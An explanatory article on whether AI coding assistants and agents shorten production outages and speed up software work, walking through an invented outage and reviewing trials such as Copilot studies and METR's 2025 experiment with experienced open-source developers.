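# Do AI tools speed up the debugging of production outages and large software systems?

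## What happens during a production outage, and where can an assistant help?

Debugging means finding and removing the fault behind a program's wrong behaviour. Most of it happens while developers write and test code, but some happens in production, the live system that customers use, where a fault can stop sales or lock people out of their mail. Engineers call an unplanned failure or degradation of a running service an incident, and a severe incident an outage. Companies that run large services have engineers take turns being on call to respond when something fails.

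An assistant is a language-model tool that answers an engineer's questions or suggests code, causes or fixes. An agent is an assistant that runs its own searches, queries and commands over many steps before it answers. It works through a harness, the program around the model that feeds it data and carries out the actions it chooses. Google and Microsoft both use such tools on their own services, and their makers present them as a way to shorten outages. How much time they can save depends first on how the time in an outage is spent.

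### One outage, from alert to repair

Take an invented online shop. It consists of microservices, small programs that call one another over a network and together make up one application. The storefront service shows the pages, checkout takes the orders and payment charges the cards. At 13:30 the payment team releases a new version that stores recent results in memory and never discards them. For half an hour nothing looks wrong. By 14:00 the memory is nearly full, the program keeps pausing to reclaim some of it, and customers start to see errors when they try to pay. (The fault comes from an example in Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, a survey of AI in the running of online services.)

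**Detection** comes at 14:10, when the failure rate at checkout passes a preset limit and a monitor pages the on-call engineer.

**Triage** means judging how bad the problem is and who should deal with it. The engineer checks whether errors appear in one region or all of them, and opens a channel to the other teams. For *Debugging Incidents in Google's Distributed Systems* (2020), Chan and Cooper interviewed the first responders to 20 incidents and found that engineers often return to this step as more information arrives.

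**Diagnosis** is the search for the root cause, the fault that set off the failure and produced symptoms elsewhere. The alert was for checkout, and the checkout team had released a new version at 13:45, so the engineer spends 15 minutes reading the wrong change. Then she restarts payment. The errors drop for a few minutes and return, because a restart clears the memory but doesn't fix the fault. At 14:50 she matches payment's memory graph to the 13:30 release.

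**Mitigation** means stopping the effect on users. She rolls payment back to its previous version, which reaches the servers in batches while a backlog of orders clears. Customers can pay normally again at 15:20.

**Repair** doesn't start until the next morning. The payment team puts a limit on the stored results, adds a test and writes a postmortem, an account of what failed and how to prevent a repeat.

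Real incidents are less orderly. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running services, advises engineers in a major outage to get the system working as well as it can, for example by sending traffic elsewhere, before they look for the root cause. Chan and Cooper found Google's engineers doing this. A coarse diagnosis is therefore often enough during an outage. The engineer at the shop needed to know which release to undo, and could find the faulty line of code later.

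### What the engineer can see

Telemetry is the data a running system records about itself. It comes mainly as logs, metrics and traces, and at 14:09 the shop's telemetry included these lines:

| Kind | One line | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Log | `14:09:12 checkout ERROR payment call timed out after 3000 ms, order 58213, attempt 3` | One event, as the program wrote it down |
| Metric | `14:09 payment memory_used 96%` | One number, measured at regular intervals |
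| Trace | `request 7f3a: storefront 9.2 s > checkout 9.1 s > payment 3.0 s + 3.0 s + 3.0 s, no reply` | The path of one request through the services, with times |

All the engineers Chan and Cooper interviewed began with metrics, to see which components were unhealthy. They typically turned to logs and traces only after identifying a broken component.

The log line above comes from checkout, but checkout has no fault. Checkout calls payment, gets no reply within three seconds, and tries again. Each failing order sends payment three requests instead of one, which slows payment further. The waiting orders use up checkout's capacity, so it responds slowly to everything, and the storefront shows error pages. Three services are now producing errors, but only one contains the cause. Zhao and colleagues point out that retries and queues can make an affected service look more abnormal than the service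 where the trouble began. From the engineer's side, Chan and Cooper found that errors in microservice systems frequently lay deeper than where they appeared.

Cloudflare (2025), whose network carries the traffic of many websites, published a timed account of such a failure. On 18 November 2025, a change to a database's permissions caused a query to return duplicate rows. A configuration file built from that query doubled in size and exceeded a limit in the software that routes customer traffic, and the software crashed. Engineers first saw errors in a storage service that depended on the routing software, and spent time trying to restore it. They also suspected an attack. The network kept recovering and failing again as good and bad versions of the file went out in turn, and Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's infrastructure, coincidentally went down at the same time.

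### How this differs from debugging on one's own machine

Suppose a developer at the same shop notices on her own laptop that the program computes the wrong shipping cost for an empty basket. She runs it again with an empty basket and gets the same wrong number. The code stays the same until she edits it, and she can halt the program at any line to look at its values. She writes a test that fails, changes the code and watches the test pass. An agent can do the same, and if its idea is wrong, the result is one failed test.

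Little of this applies to a production outage. According to Google's chapter, a reproducible test case makes debugging much faster, but live systems often do not allow one, because the system may fail only in a particular state or users cannot tolerate more downtime. Microsoft (2026) traced its outage of 12 November 2026, which cut users off from their mailboxes, to a latent Windows defect in gateway servers. The defect surfaced only when planned maintenance, a shift of traffic from Teams and the North American peak coincided, a combination that a developer would not come across on a laptop.

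The system also keeps changing during the outage. Other teams release new versions, automatic scaling adds servers, and the engineer's own actions alter the evidence. When she restarted payment, she erased the full memory that was her best clue. She has no test to confirm a fix, so she can only watch whether the error rate falls and stays down. It fell for several minutes after the restart, even though the restart had fixed nothing. A wrong action can also cause further damage. In one outage that Chan and Cooper describe, an engineer tried to give a service more quota, misread the tool, and removed a back-end server in one location, which raised the error rates in the others.

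### How outages end

Many outages end without anyone writing new code. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, reviewed all 156 severe incidents on a Microsoft platform for serving AI models between April and June 2025 and recorded the first effective action in each.

| What ended the incident | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No action beyond monitoring | 75 | 48% |
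| Hotfix (a change to code or configuration) | 44 | 28% |
| More capacity | 15 | 10% |
| Restart | 14 | 9% |
| Traffic sent elsewhere | 7 | 4% |
| Deployment deleted | 1 | 1% |

Their scheme has no category for rollbacks, but *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) counted them in an earlier set of severe Microsoft incidents that ran to February 2024. Rollbacks ended 15.2% of these incidents, restarts or rebuilds 3.1% and traffic shifts 2.7%, about a fifth in all. Another 19.7% resolved on their own. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the incidents, but code fixes ended only 7.6%, because a fix takes time to design, write and take through the release process.

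I would not rely on the exact shares for an online shop, because both studies cover AI services at one company. In the other Microsoft cloud services that Chen and colleagues used for comparison, more than half of the incidents ended with an improvised, one-off measure. *Failures and Fixes* (2020), an older and much smaller study, found by contrast that deploying a corrected version helped to end seven incidents and a rollback only five. It also notes that a rollback does not restore everything a system has stored. If the shop's faulty release had written wrong charges to the database, they would still be there at 15:20.

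Rollbacks may also become harder. In the Google paper *AI in SRE* (site reliability engineering, the company's name for running services dependably), Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues expect AI coding tools to multiply the number of changes that reach production. Returning to the last good version could then undo dozens of unrelated changes, including security patches. The researchers want AI to write small, targeted fixes quickly instead. If that works, new code will end more outages than it does in these figures.

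### What assistants and agents do at each stage

AI mostly supplements monitors in detecting outages. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe Google's Detectr, which groups complaints from support tickets, forums and social media into reports of probable outages. This can help where monitoring is still immature, as in AI services. Chen and colleagues found that people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the AI-service incidents they studied, compared with 13.7% in other services.

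Google has a read-only triage system that intercepts an alert before it reaches a person. It has about two minutes to attach recent releases, related anomalies and similar past incidents, each with a link to the data. At the shop, such a system could have shown the engineer the 13:30 and 13:45 releases at 14:12.

Diagnosis attracts the most effort. Zhao and colleagues audited 22 language-model systems and classed 12 under it. A diagnostic agent queries telemetry, forms a hypothesis and queries again. *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026) walks through a simulated case. The agent recommends a restart, which fails. It then finds that the failing job is the only unhealthy one in its cluster, which points to the job's own code or configuration, and in under two minutes it locates a bad configuration change. Google makes the tool and staged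 the outage, so the case shows the steps but is not evidence of how often they succeed.

Companies limit what assistants do during mitigation. Assistants can retrieve a runbook (the written steps for diagnosing and fixing a known kind of failure) or recommend an action from a short list, such as a restart, rollback or traffic shift. Google's AI Operator goes further by carrying out mitigations for minor incidents on its own, though it waits for an engineer's approval on critical operations. Few published systems can act on a service. Two of the 22 systems in the audit can, while six run their own queries without changing anything and 14 only advise.

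After the outage, agents draft the code change, the handover notes and the postmortem. In *AI in SRE*, a shorter Google article, Malesevic and Heiser list all of the paperwork among the tasks they have handed over to agents. This may save engineers hours of work, but it comes too late to shorten the outage.

### A time budget

In the shop's 80-minute outage, detection took 10 minutes, diagnosis (with triage) 40 and recovery 30. If an assistant halved the diagnosis time, the outage would last 10 + 20 + 30 = 60 minutes, which is 25% shorter. The fraction saved is the stage's share of the outage multiplied by the fraction cut from that stage, here 40/80 × 1/2 = 1/4. Even an instant and correct diagnosis would leave 40 minutes of detection and recovery.

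The measured time savings also depend on when the measurement starts and stops. Time to mitigation usually runs from detection to the end of the effect on users. At the shop it falls from 70 minutes to 50, or 29%. Ranganathan and colleagues start the same measure at the onset of the failure, which makes the reduction 25%. Time to resolution runs until someone closes the incident, and its average often appears as MTTR. If the shop closes its incidents only after the repair next morning, the 20 minutes saved are a very small share of the total. Firms and even teams within a firm disagree about what counts as "fixed" or "resolved", according to *What does good incident management look like?*, a report by the vendor incident.io, so their averages are hard to compare.

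Cloudflare's timeline of a real outage can be broken down the same way. Customers saw the first errors at 11:28, and an automated test caught them at 11:31. By 13:37 the engineers were confident that the configuration file was the trigger, and at 14:30 most traffic was flowing again. Detection therefore took 3 minutes, diagnosis 126 and recovery 53. Halving the diagnosis time would have saved 63 of these 182 minutes, or 35%. The saving falls to 19% if the outage is measured until 17:06, when the last services recovered. This calculation assumes that each stage ended before the next began, but the stages overlapped. By 13:05, before they knew the cause, engineers had already reduced the harm by routing two services around the failing software.

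In Ranganathan and colleagues' data, 48% of incidents needed only monitoring. Diagnosing these faster probably changes little for users, though it may still spare engineers some work.

### How to tell whether a tool saved time

A randomized trial assigns the AI tool to people or incidents by chance, so the groups with and without it should otherwise differ only by luck. In an observational comparison, the groups may have differed from the start. For example, Chen and colleagues found that incidents with a troubleshooting guide ended sooner than those without one, but engineers write guides for familiar failures, which are probably easier anyway. This distortion is called a selection effect. Google's paper reports a 10% cut in time to mitigation from an A/B test, which is a randomized trial, and a 44% cut for a different tool with no trial described.

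A confidence interval is a range, calculated from a sample, that indicates how far chance could have moved a result. If researchers repeated a study many times, about 95 in 100 of their 95% intervals would contain the true value. Ranganathan and colleagues had 31 of their incidents labelled a second time and measured agreement at 0.89, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. With so few incidents, the 95% interval was wide, from 0.75 to 1.00. When the interval around a time saving includes zero, the data are compatible with the tool having saved no time.

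## Do AI coding tools make developers faster?

Most studies of AI tools for programmers have measured the writing of new code. Writing is easier to study than debugging because researchers can time everyone on the same assignment without breaking a live service. In the main trials, developers worked faster with AI, by a lot on a toy assignment and by less on company code. Code review and release have sped up much less, and they matter more to on-call engineers than writing code does.

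### Trials of code completion, 2022 to 2024

Peng and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, tested GitHub Copilot on 95 freelance programmers in May and June 2022, just before its general release. Copilot then suggested lines and whole functions as the programmer typed. They randomly gave it to 45 of the programmers. All 95 had to write a small JavaScript web server that passed twelve automated tests, and they earned more for finishing sooner. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and the others 161, a 55.8% reduction (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%).

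The set-up probably favoured the tool. The server only had to read a line of text and return the right reply, without handling real network traffic, and nobody had to understand a colleague's code first. Copilot was also trained on public code, where small web servers are common. The averages cover only the 35 people in each group who finished, and most of the researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft.

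*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed three randomized trials of Copilot, covering 4,867 developers doing their ordinary work. Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer ran the trials in 2022 and 2023 while deciding how widely to adopt the tool. The researchers counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues review before they join the shared code. Developers who used Copilot completed 26% more of them a week, and the standard error implies a 95% interval from about 6% to 46%.

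That figure is an indirect estimate, because many developers ignored the offer. Only 8.5% of those invited at Microsoft signed up in the first two weeks, and reminder emails five months later raised the share to 42.5%. Over the first 29 weeks, the whole invited group completed 3.9% more pull requests than the group without an invitation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To estimate the effect on actual users, the researchers divided this difference by the gap in use between the two groups, which averaged about 18 percentage points. That gives roughly 22% (3.9 / 0.18). Their main estimate of 26% is calculated in a similar way but gives more weight to the weeks when the gap was widest. The method is sound as long as an invitation changes output only by getting people to use the tool, but it magnifies the noise along with the effect.

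The estimated gains at each company were noisy. They were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's was distinguishable from zero. Accenture abandoned another trial after layoffs affected 42% of the participants. The data from that trial pointed to 39% fewer pull requests, though with a very large margin of error, and including them lowers the combined gain from 26% to 21%.

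Cui and colleagues also report larger gains for less experienced developers. At Microsoft, developers with shorter service completed 39% more pull requests and those with longer service 13% more, but a gap of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.21). Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes an analysis by Daniotti and colleagues in which the gains instead came entirely from experienced programmers, although beginners used AI for more of their code (37% against 27%). The juniors in the two studies are different groups, since someone with two years at Microsoft may have coded for a decade. Even so, these results don't justify planning on-call staffing around the idea that AI helps juniors most.

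Google ran its trial in the summer of 2024 on a task closer to everyday work. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, randomly assigned 96 of the company's engineers to work with or without three AI features: code completion, automatic adjustment of pasted code, and edits from a written instruction. The engineers received ten files with 474 lines of unfamiliar code and had to build a service that writes log messages to Google's internal storage. They had to search the company's code, change build and test files, and get every test to pass. Engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, compared with 114 for those without it.

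By chance, however, the AI group contained more people who code at least five hours a day (44% against 28%), and those people finished about a third faster whatever tools they had. After adjusting for this and for seniority, the researchers estimated that AI reduced the time taken by 21%, with a 95% interval from 40% less time to 3% more, which includes no change. The researchers also acknowledge that Google was testing its own tools on its own staff.

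The Google and Copilot figures both show a gain of about a quarter in company work. Someone who needs 21% less time for each piece of work can finish 1 / 0.79 = 1.27 times as much in a day, which is very close to the 26% rise in pull requests. The web-server result, from a toy task, converts to 2.3 times as much.

### More code, but fewer extra releases

The tools in those trials completed code as a person typed. Agents that edit many files and run tests themselves spread in 2025, and two large observational comparisons from 2026 cover them.

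*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. Developers could use the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code without a spending limit. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

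AI may not have caused all of this increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using the tools, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use had not changed. This removes the effect of anything that affected everyone, such as holidays or pressure to meet the target. By this measure, output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and reached about 1.5 times its old level with the heavy use of April 2026. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once in early 2026, and may be due to better models or something else that changed at the company.

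Developers also chose how heavily to use the tools. The top quarter of users roughly tripled their output within nine months, while light users gained nothing. Heavy use may have made people more productive, or the most productive people may have used the tools most. The researchers checked whether developers were gaming the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

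Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the platform where many teams store their code. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active person in the same week one year earlier, because many current non-adopters may use AI privately. The effects for developers who had adopted code completion, agents that work alongside them and agents that work alone were as follows.

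| Stage of the work | Output after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files edited | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of edits) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 times |

The 2.8 in the middle is the widely quoted 180% rise in coding activity, and the 1.3 in the last row is a 30% rise in releases. Even the rise in releases may overstate what users gained. The researchers found more new apps since mid-2025 in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, but total use of new apps did not rise. The data cover public projects and app stores but not most software that companies build for internal use, so the 1.3 may not apply to a bank's payment system.

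### Why the measures part ways

Suppose the payment team at the online shop opens ten pull requests a week, and its reviewers can check twelve. With an agent, the team writes each pull request in half the time and opens twenty a week. The team is twice as fast if we measure writing time or pull requests opened. But reviewers can still check only twelve, so finished work rises by 20%, and the review queue grows by eight pull requests every week.

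Demirer and colleagues put this into a formula. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by *A*, the output of the next stage grows by a factor of

[θ · A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ describes how strongly the next stage depends on incoming work rather than on the human effort put in there, and the elasticity σ describes how well extra incoming work can replace that effort. The researchers estimate σ at 0.25 (ρ = −3), which means the two are poor substitutes. If θ is 0.5, for illustration, doubling the code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and even an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%. Similarly, in the 80-minute outage, an instant diagnosis still left 40 minutes of detection and recovery.

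The formula assumes that human effort at the later stages stays fixed, but a company can escape that limit by checking less, as the one that He and colleagues studied did. Its volume of pull requests grew 3.1 times while its number of human reviewers grew 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers came to cover 84% of pull requests, and output kept climbing because they had taken over part of the checking.

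It is hard to tell from the usual statistics whether that harms reliability. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, stayed a steady or slightly falling share of all pull requests, and the researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But they also estimate that at April 2026 usage each developer made 1.8 times as many pull requests and 1.4 times as many reverts. At the shop, 100 releases a month with 2% faulty means two bad releases, and 200 releases at the same rate means four. Each release is as safe as before, but the on-call engineer gets twice as many alerts from them. She also has more recent changes to rule out each time, and she already lost 15 minutes reading the wrong one. The researchers did not measure incidents, so nobody can tell from their data how many outages the extra code caused.

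Delivery speed is similarly ambiguous. DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, uses a measure called lead time for changes, which He and colleagues calculated from a developer's first commit to when the pull request was merged or closed. By this measure, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took 22% longer than the same author's other work of similar size in the same month, though the number of changes rose. The researchers caution that the labelled pull requests may have been harder work, and they point out that DORA's measures assume humans write the code. DORA's 2025 report put AI adoption at 90%, which leaves few teams without AI for comparison.

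### Why the results are hard to compare

| Study | Comparison | What the researchers counted | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Randomized, 95 freelancers | Minutes to finish a toy server | 56% less time |
| Cui and colleagues | Randomized, 4,867 employees | Pull requests a week | 26% more |
| Paradis and colleagues | Randomized, 96 engineers | Minutes to finish a logging service | 21% less time, interval includes zero |
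| He and colleagues | Observational, 802 employees | Pull requests a month | About 50% more per developer |
| Demirer and colleagues | Observational, over 100,000 GitHub users | Commits and releases | 180% more commits, 30% more releases |

These five studies define productivity in several ways, and the wider literature uses far more definitions. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed 45 papers and reports on AI coding assistants and counted 187 different markers, meaning anything a study treats as a sign of productivity. A typical paper uses five. Time is the most common category, but researchers have recorded task completion time in seconds, minutes, hours and percentages, using stopwatches, rating scales and interviews. Even closely related measures can give conflicting results. One paper in the review reported that pull requests took longer to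 merge but that more of them merged on time. The reviewers concluded that they could usually compare the direction of two findings but not their size.

The results also depend on how researchers measure them. In the review by Wittig and colleagues, 71% of results based on developers' own perceptions were positive and 7% were negative, compared with 55% and 14% of results based on objective measurements. The reviewers call these comparisons exploratory because several results can come from the same paper. Some questionnaires cannot distinguish harm from no effect, because a developer who disagrees that AI improves her productivity may mean that it changed nothing or that it slowed her down.

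Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 people at IBM in May 2025 for *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise*. They found that 88% felt more productive with an assistant. Forty-four people estimated a gain of at least 25%, in line with the Google trial, but 26 of those estimated 50% or more, nearly double what that trial measured. The freelancers in the web-server experiment instead underestimated their gain from Copilot, guessing 35% when the measured gain was larger.

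Results also differ because of context, which few studies record well. Wittig and colleagues found 44 factors that researchers had suggested as influences on their results, such as experience with the tool or the complexity of the task, but the median paper discussed only one. Almost half of the 44 appear only in METR's 2025 trial, in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI. In papers that examined complexity, the gains tended to shrink as tasks became harder, which is a discouraging sign for using AI to debug outages.

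### Experiments in which the task was a bug

Vukovic and colleagues reviewed 35 surveys and found that debugging was among the tasks covered most often. But the controlled experiments from 2025 and 2026 described here, in which people must find or fix a bug, are far smaller than the Copilot field trials, and their results conflict.

The most favourable result comes from *Time Travel* (2025), which tested an aid for `git bisect`. Git records changes to code, and its bisect command helps an engineer find the change that introduced a bug. The engineer tests the version in the middle of the history, discards the half that cannot contain the faulty change, and repeats. Searching a thousand changes takes about ten tests. The slow part is judging at each step whether the program misbehaves, so the tool has a language model read the code, point to a suspect snippet and explain its reasoning, and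 the developer confirms or rejects the answer. Seven developers, all new to the codebase, each handled one bug by hand and another with the tool. They reported spending 45.6% less time on bugs that stemmed from parallel development and from dependencies.

This is close to what the on-call engineer at the shop needed, which was the release to undo. But the evidence is thin. Seven people worked on two bugs each, so one unusually hard bug could shift the average of the 14 sessions a good deal. The researchers also picked participants who were motivated to adopt new technology, which probably favors the tool.

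By contrast, *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025) found that programmers correcting faulty programs without a language model solved more tasks and submitted fewer wrong solutions than those using one. They worked in a setting built around static verification, in which software checks properties of a program without running it. The timing data were inconclusive but suggested some benefit from AI on the easier tasks. The paper warns against simply concluding that AI help hurts debugging. Too few participants had experience with static verification to compare experts with novices, and few regularly used the language involved, Eiffel. The result could be because a programmer who cannot judge a proposed fix may be worse off with a plausible wrong one than with none. On-call engineers face the same problem when a failure lies in a service they do not own.

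Measuring only time can make a useful coding tool look as if it slows developers down. *Beyond the Traceback* (2026) compared three kinds of error message among 103 people repairing short pieces of code: the programming language's standard message and two styles of rewrite by a language model. Each person had three attempts, and the researchers recorded both how many people succeeded and how long the successful ones took. Suppose, for example, that six of ten people fix a bug without help, in five minutes each. With help, the same six still take five minutes, and three others who would otherwise have failed succeed in 14. The average time among those who succeed rises from 5 minutes to 8, even though the help allowed three more people to fix the bug.

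A fix can also pass the tests without removing the flaw. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) had people repair security flaws with and without a language model, with 30 minutes for each. They could run a visible set of tests freely. After the final submission, the researchers ran hidden tests to catch repairs that passed the visible ones but left the flaw in place. In production, customers can run into flaws that the tests missed. The shop's engineer saw something similar when errors dropped for a few minutes after the restart.

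The large trials tested writing code, so they cannot show how well AI finds the cause of an outage. Participants started with a written goal and, in the web-server and logging tasks, with tests that showed when they had met it. An on-call engineer starts with symptoms and must work out what to test. Once someone has found the faulty line, fixing it is a small coding task, and a reasonable guess is that AI speeds it up by around a quarter. That would shorten few outages, since code fixes ended only 7.6% of the severe Microsoft incidents that Chen and colleagues studied.

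In the company data, He and colleagues found that starting to use AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. This gives reason to doubt how much AI helps with older systems. The company's older code includes a core that dates from 2012, and many production services also run on long-lived code. Bug-fixing pull requests per developer rose to 2.6 times their former number, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The researchers had no records from the company's bug tracker, so they could not tell whether developers were fixing old defects faster or repairing new ones that the AI had written.

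## How much time does correcting an assistant cost?

A developer who asks an assistant for help has to write the request, wait, read the answer, and fix or discard whatever is wrong with it. In the timed trials of Copilot and Google's tools, these steps took less time than the tools saved, but the participants were building something new or working in code they had never seen. In 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, ran a trial with experienced developers doing real work in code they knew well. These developers were slower with AI, although they believed it had made them faster.

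### METR's 2025 trial

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects, including the machine-learning library scikit-learn and the main compiler for the programming language Haskell. The projects were ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code on average. The developers had worked on their own project for an average of five years, so they knew it about as well as an on-call engineer knows a service her team has run for years.

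Each developer listed work that the project needed anyway, such as bug reports and feature requests, and broke larger jobs into pieces of two hours or less where possible. They estimated how long each piece would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that piece. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

On tasks where AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. METR paid $150 an hour, so nobody earned more by rushing. The recorded time covered active work until the change was ready to merge into the project, including corrections a reviewer asked for, so a sloppy fix would have taken its author more time later.

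Tasks with AI took 19% longer, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. The raw averages were 34% apart, but chance had given the AI group slightly harder tasks. Developers had forecast 116 minutes without AI for those tasks and 106 for the others. To correct for this, the researchers fitted the equation

log *T* = α + β · *AI* + δ · log *F*

where *T* is the time a task took, *F* is the developer's forecast for doing it without AI, and *AI* is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not. The term with *F* accounts for difficulty, so β measures what AI adds to a task of a given forecast length. The percentage change is e^β − 1, and a 19% slowdown corresponds to a β of about 0.17.

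The developers timed themselves, which could have biased the result, but on tasks with usable screen recordings, the slowdown was 25% measured from the recordings and 24% from the developers' own times. Three quarters of the developers were slower with AI. The confidence interval for the slowdown only just excludes zero, so the trial is stronger evidence that AI did not speed up these developers in early 2025 than it is for any exact figure.

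### The gap between felt and measured speed

| Who estimated or measured | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Developers, before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers, after the study | 20% less |
| 34 economics experts | 39% less |
| 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

A task that needed 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but afterwards the developers thought it had taken about 80. They were reasonable judges of time in general, and their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, where 1 would be a perfect match. They also had some sense of where AI would help, since it did not slow them down on the tasks for which they had forecast a saving of a third or more. However, they expected too much from AI on nearly all the tasks.

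Nobody has fully explained the gap, and Nate Rush, one of the researchers, said in IBM's *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the study does not settle the question. Working with an assistant may feel easier, and people may mistake that ease for speed. Some participants said tasks took less effort with AI, though another noticed no difference, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study ended. Developers also never see how long the same task would have taken the other way. They can underestimate the gain too, as freelancers did in the Copilot web-server experiment.

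An engineer's feeling that an assistant saved her 20 minutes during an outage is weak evidence that it did. Incident records at least contain timestamps, which a company can compare across many incidents.

### Where the time went

The developers recorded their screens. METR's labellers marked each activity in 143 hours of video to within about ten seconds, and the researchers kept 74 tasks after discarding broken or doubtful recordings. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. They were also idle somewhat more often, with nothing happening on the screen.

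Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of the time on AI tasks, and waiting took about 4%. On the task that grew from 100 minutes to 119, that is roughly 11 minutes and 5 minutes, or nearly the whole increase. Prompting and idling added more time, while faster typing and searching saved some. The sum is only a rough guide, because the labellers began with the shorter recordings.

The developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. A developer who rejects a suggestion has still spent time asking for it, waiting for it and reading it. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve an issue with AI, then undid every change and wrote the solution by hand. Accepted suggestions also took work. Three quarters of the developers said they read every line of AI code. All the developers had to modify it, and 56% often had to make major changes.

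*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) cites an older study by Mozannar and colleagues, who observed 21 programmers using Copilot. The programmers spent 22% of their time evaluating suggestions and 14% writing code. Acceptance rates, which tool makers often publish, don't include this evaluation time.

### Why these developers lost time

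Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations and found evidence for five. They warn that the trial is too small to test subgroups properly, so their account of the causes is tentative.

The main cause of the slowdown was developers' over-optimism about AI. Without it, there should have been no slowdown, because using AI was optional and developers could have stopped if they noticed it was slowing them down. The AI's unreliable output and the size and complexity of the projects also contributed.

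The developers' expertise also limited how much an assistant could help. They lost more time on types of tasks they had done before and on tasks they could complete without looking anything up. They found AI useful for unfamiliar work. One developer, who had never worked with Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when code changes), estimated that the task would have taken three more hours without AI. Another learned from Cursor about a test function in the project's code.

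The explanation that matters most for debugging is that much of what a maintainer knows about a project is unwritten, so it never reaches the model. One participant compared the AI to a new contributor and complained that it "doesn't pick the right location to make the edits". Another described a line of code that had to stay because of an odd case of backwards compatibility. The developers knew what data would pass through the code, information the model had no access to. A developer can explain such things in a prompt, but has to remember that they need explaining and spend time writing them down. Robbes and colleagues report that Kumar and colleagues, who watched 19 developers work with Cursor, also identified missing knowledge of this kind as the main barrier.

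Production services depend heavily on such knowledge. The engineer at the online shop might know that payment always slows down while the finance team runs its weekly report, though no document mentions it. An assistant without that fact could present the slowdown as a promising lead. She would dismiss it in seconds, but a colleague new to the team might investigate it.

It is unclear whether AI slowed bug fixes more or less than other work. Developers labelled each task as a bug fix, new feature, exploration or refactor (a reorganisation of code that leaves its behaviour unchanged), but the researchers did not include task type among the 20 explanations they tested. The interval for the overall slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, and an estimate from a quarter of the data would have a far wider one. The results on familiarity suggest that how well the developer knows the faulty code may matter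 more than whether the task is a bug fix.

The programmer Simon Willison proposed a different explanation, that AI tools have a much steeper learning curve than most people expect, and pointed out that 56% of the participants had never used Cursor. There is little support for this in the data, though they do not rule it out. Developers with earlier Cursor experience slowed down about as much as the others, and practice made no clear difference over the first 30 to 50 hours. Only one developer had more than 50 hours of experience. That developer did get faster, but METR notes that long use of AI may weaken a developer's unaided skills, which would make AI look better by comparison.

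### One participant's account

Domenic Denicola, who took part in the trial, described it on his site, domenic.me. He has run jsdom, a project of about a million lines that reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript, since 2012 and is its only active maintainer. Over weekends in March and April 2025 he completed 19 tasks in about 31 hours, nine with AI allowed and ten without.

He was most surprised by how badly Cursor's agent matched the project's style. He asked it for many small tests, and the neighboring folder was full of examples. The agent still left out the link to the bug each test covered, tested invented cases instead of the one a user had reported, and added needless comments. After he refined his prompt, it would produce three or four good tests in a row and then go badly wrong, so he had to restart the session. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro kept adding a constant that does not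 exist in the web standard he was implementing, because older parts of the standard have similar ones. He argued with it about this at some length.

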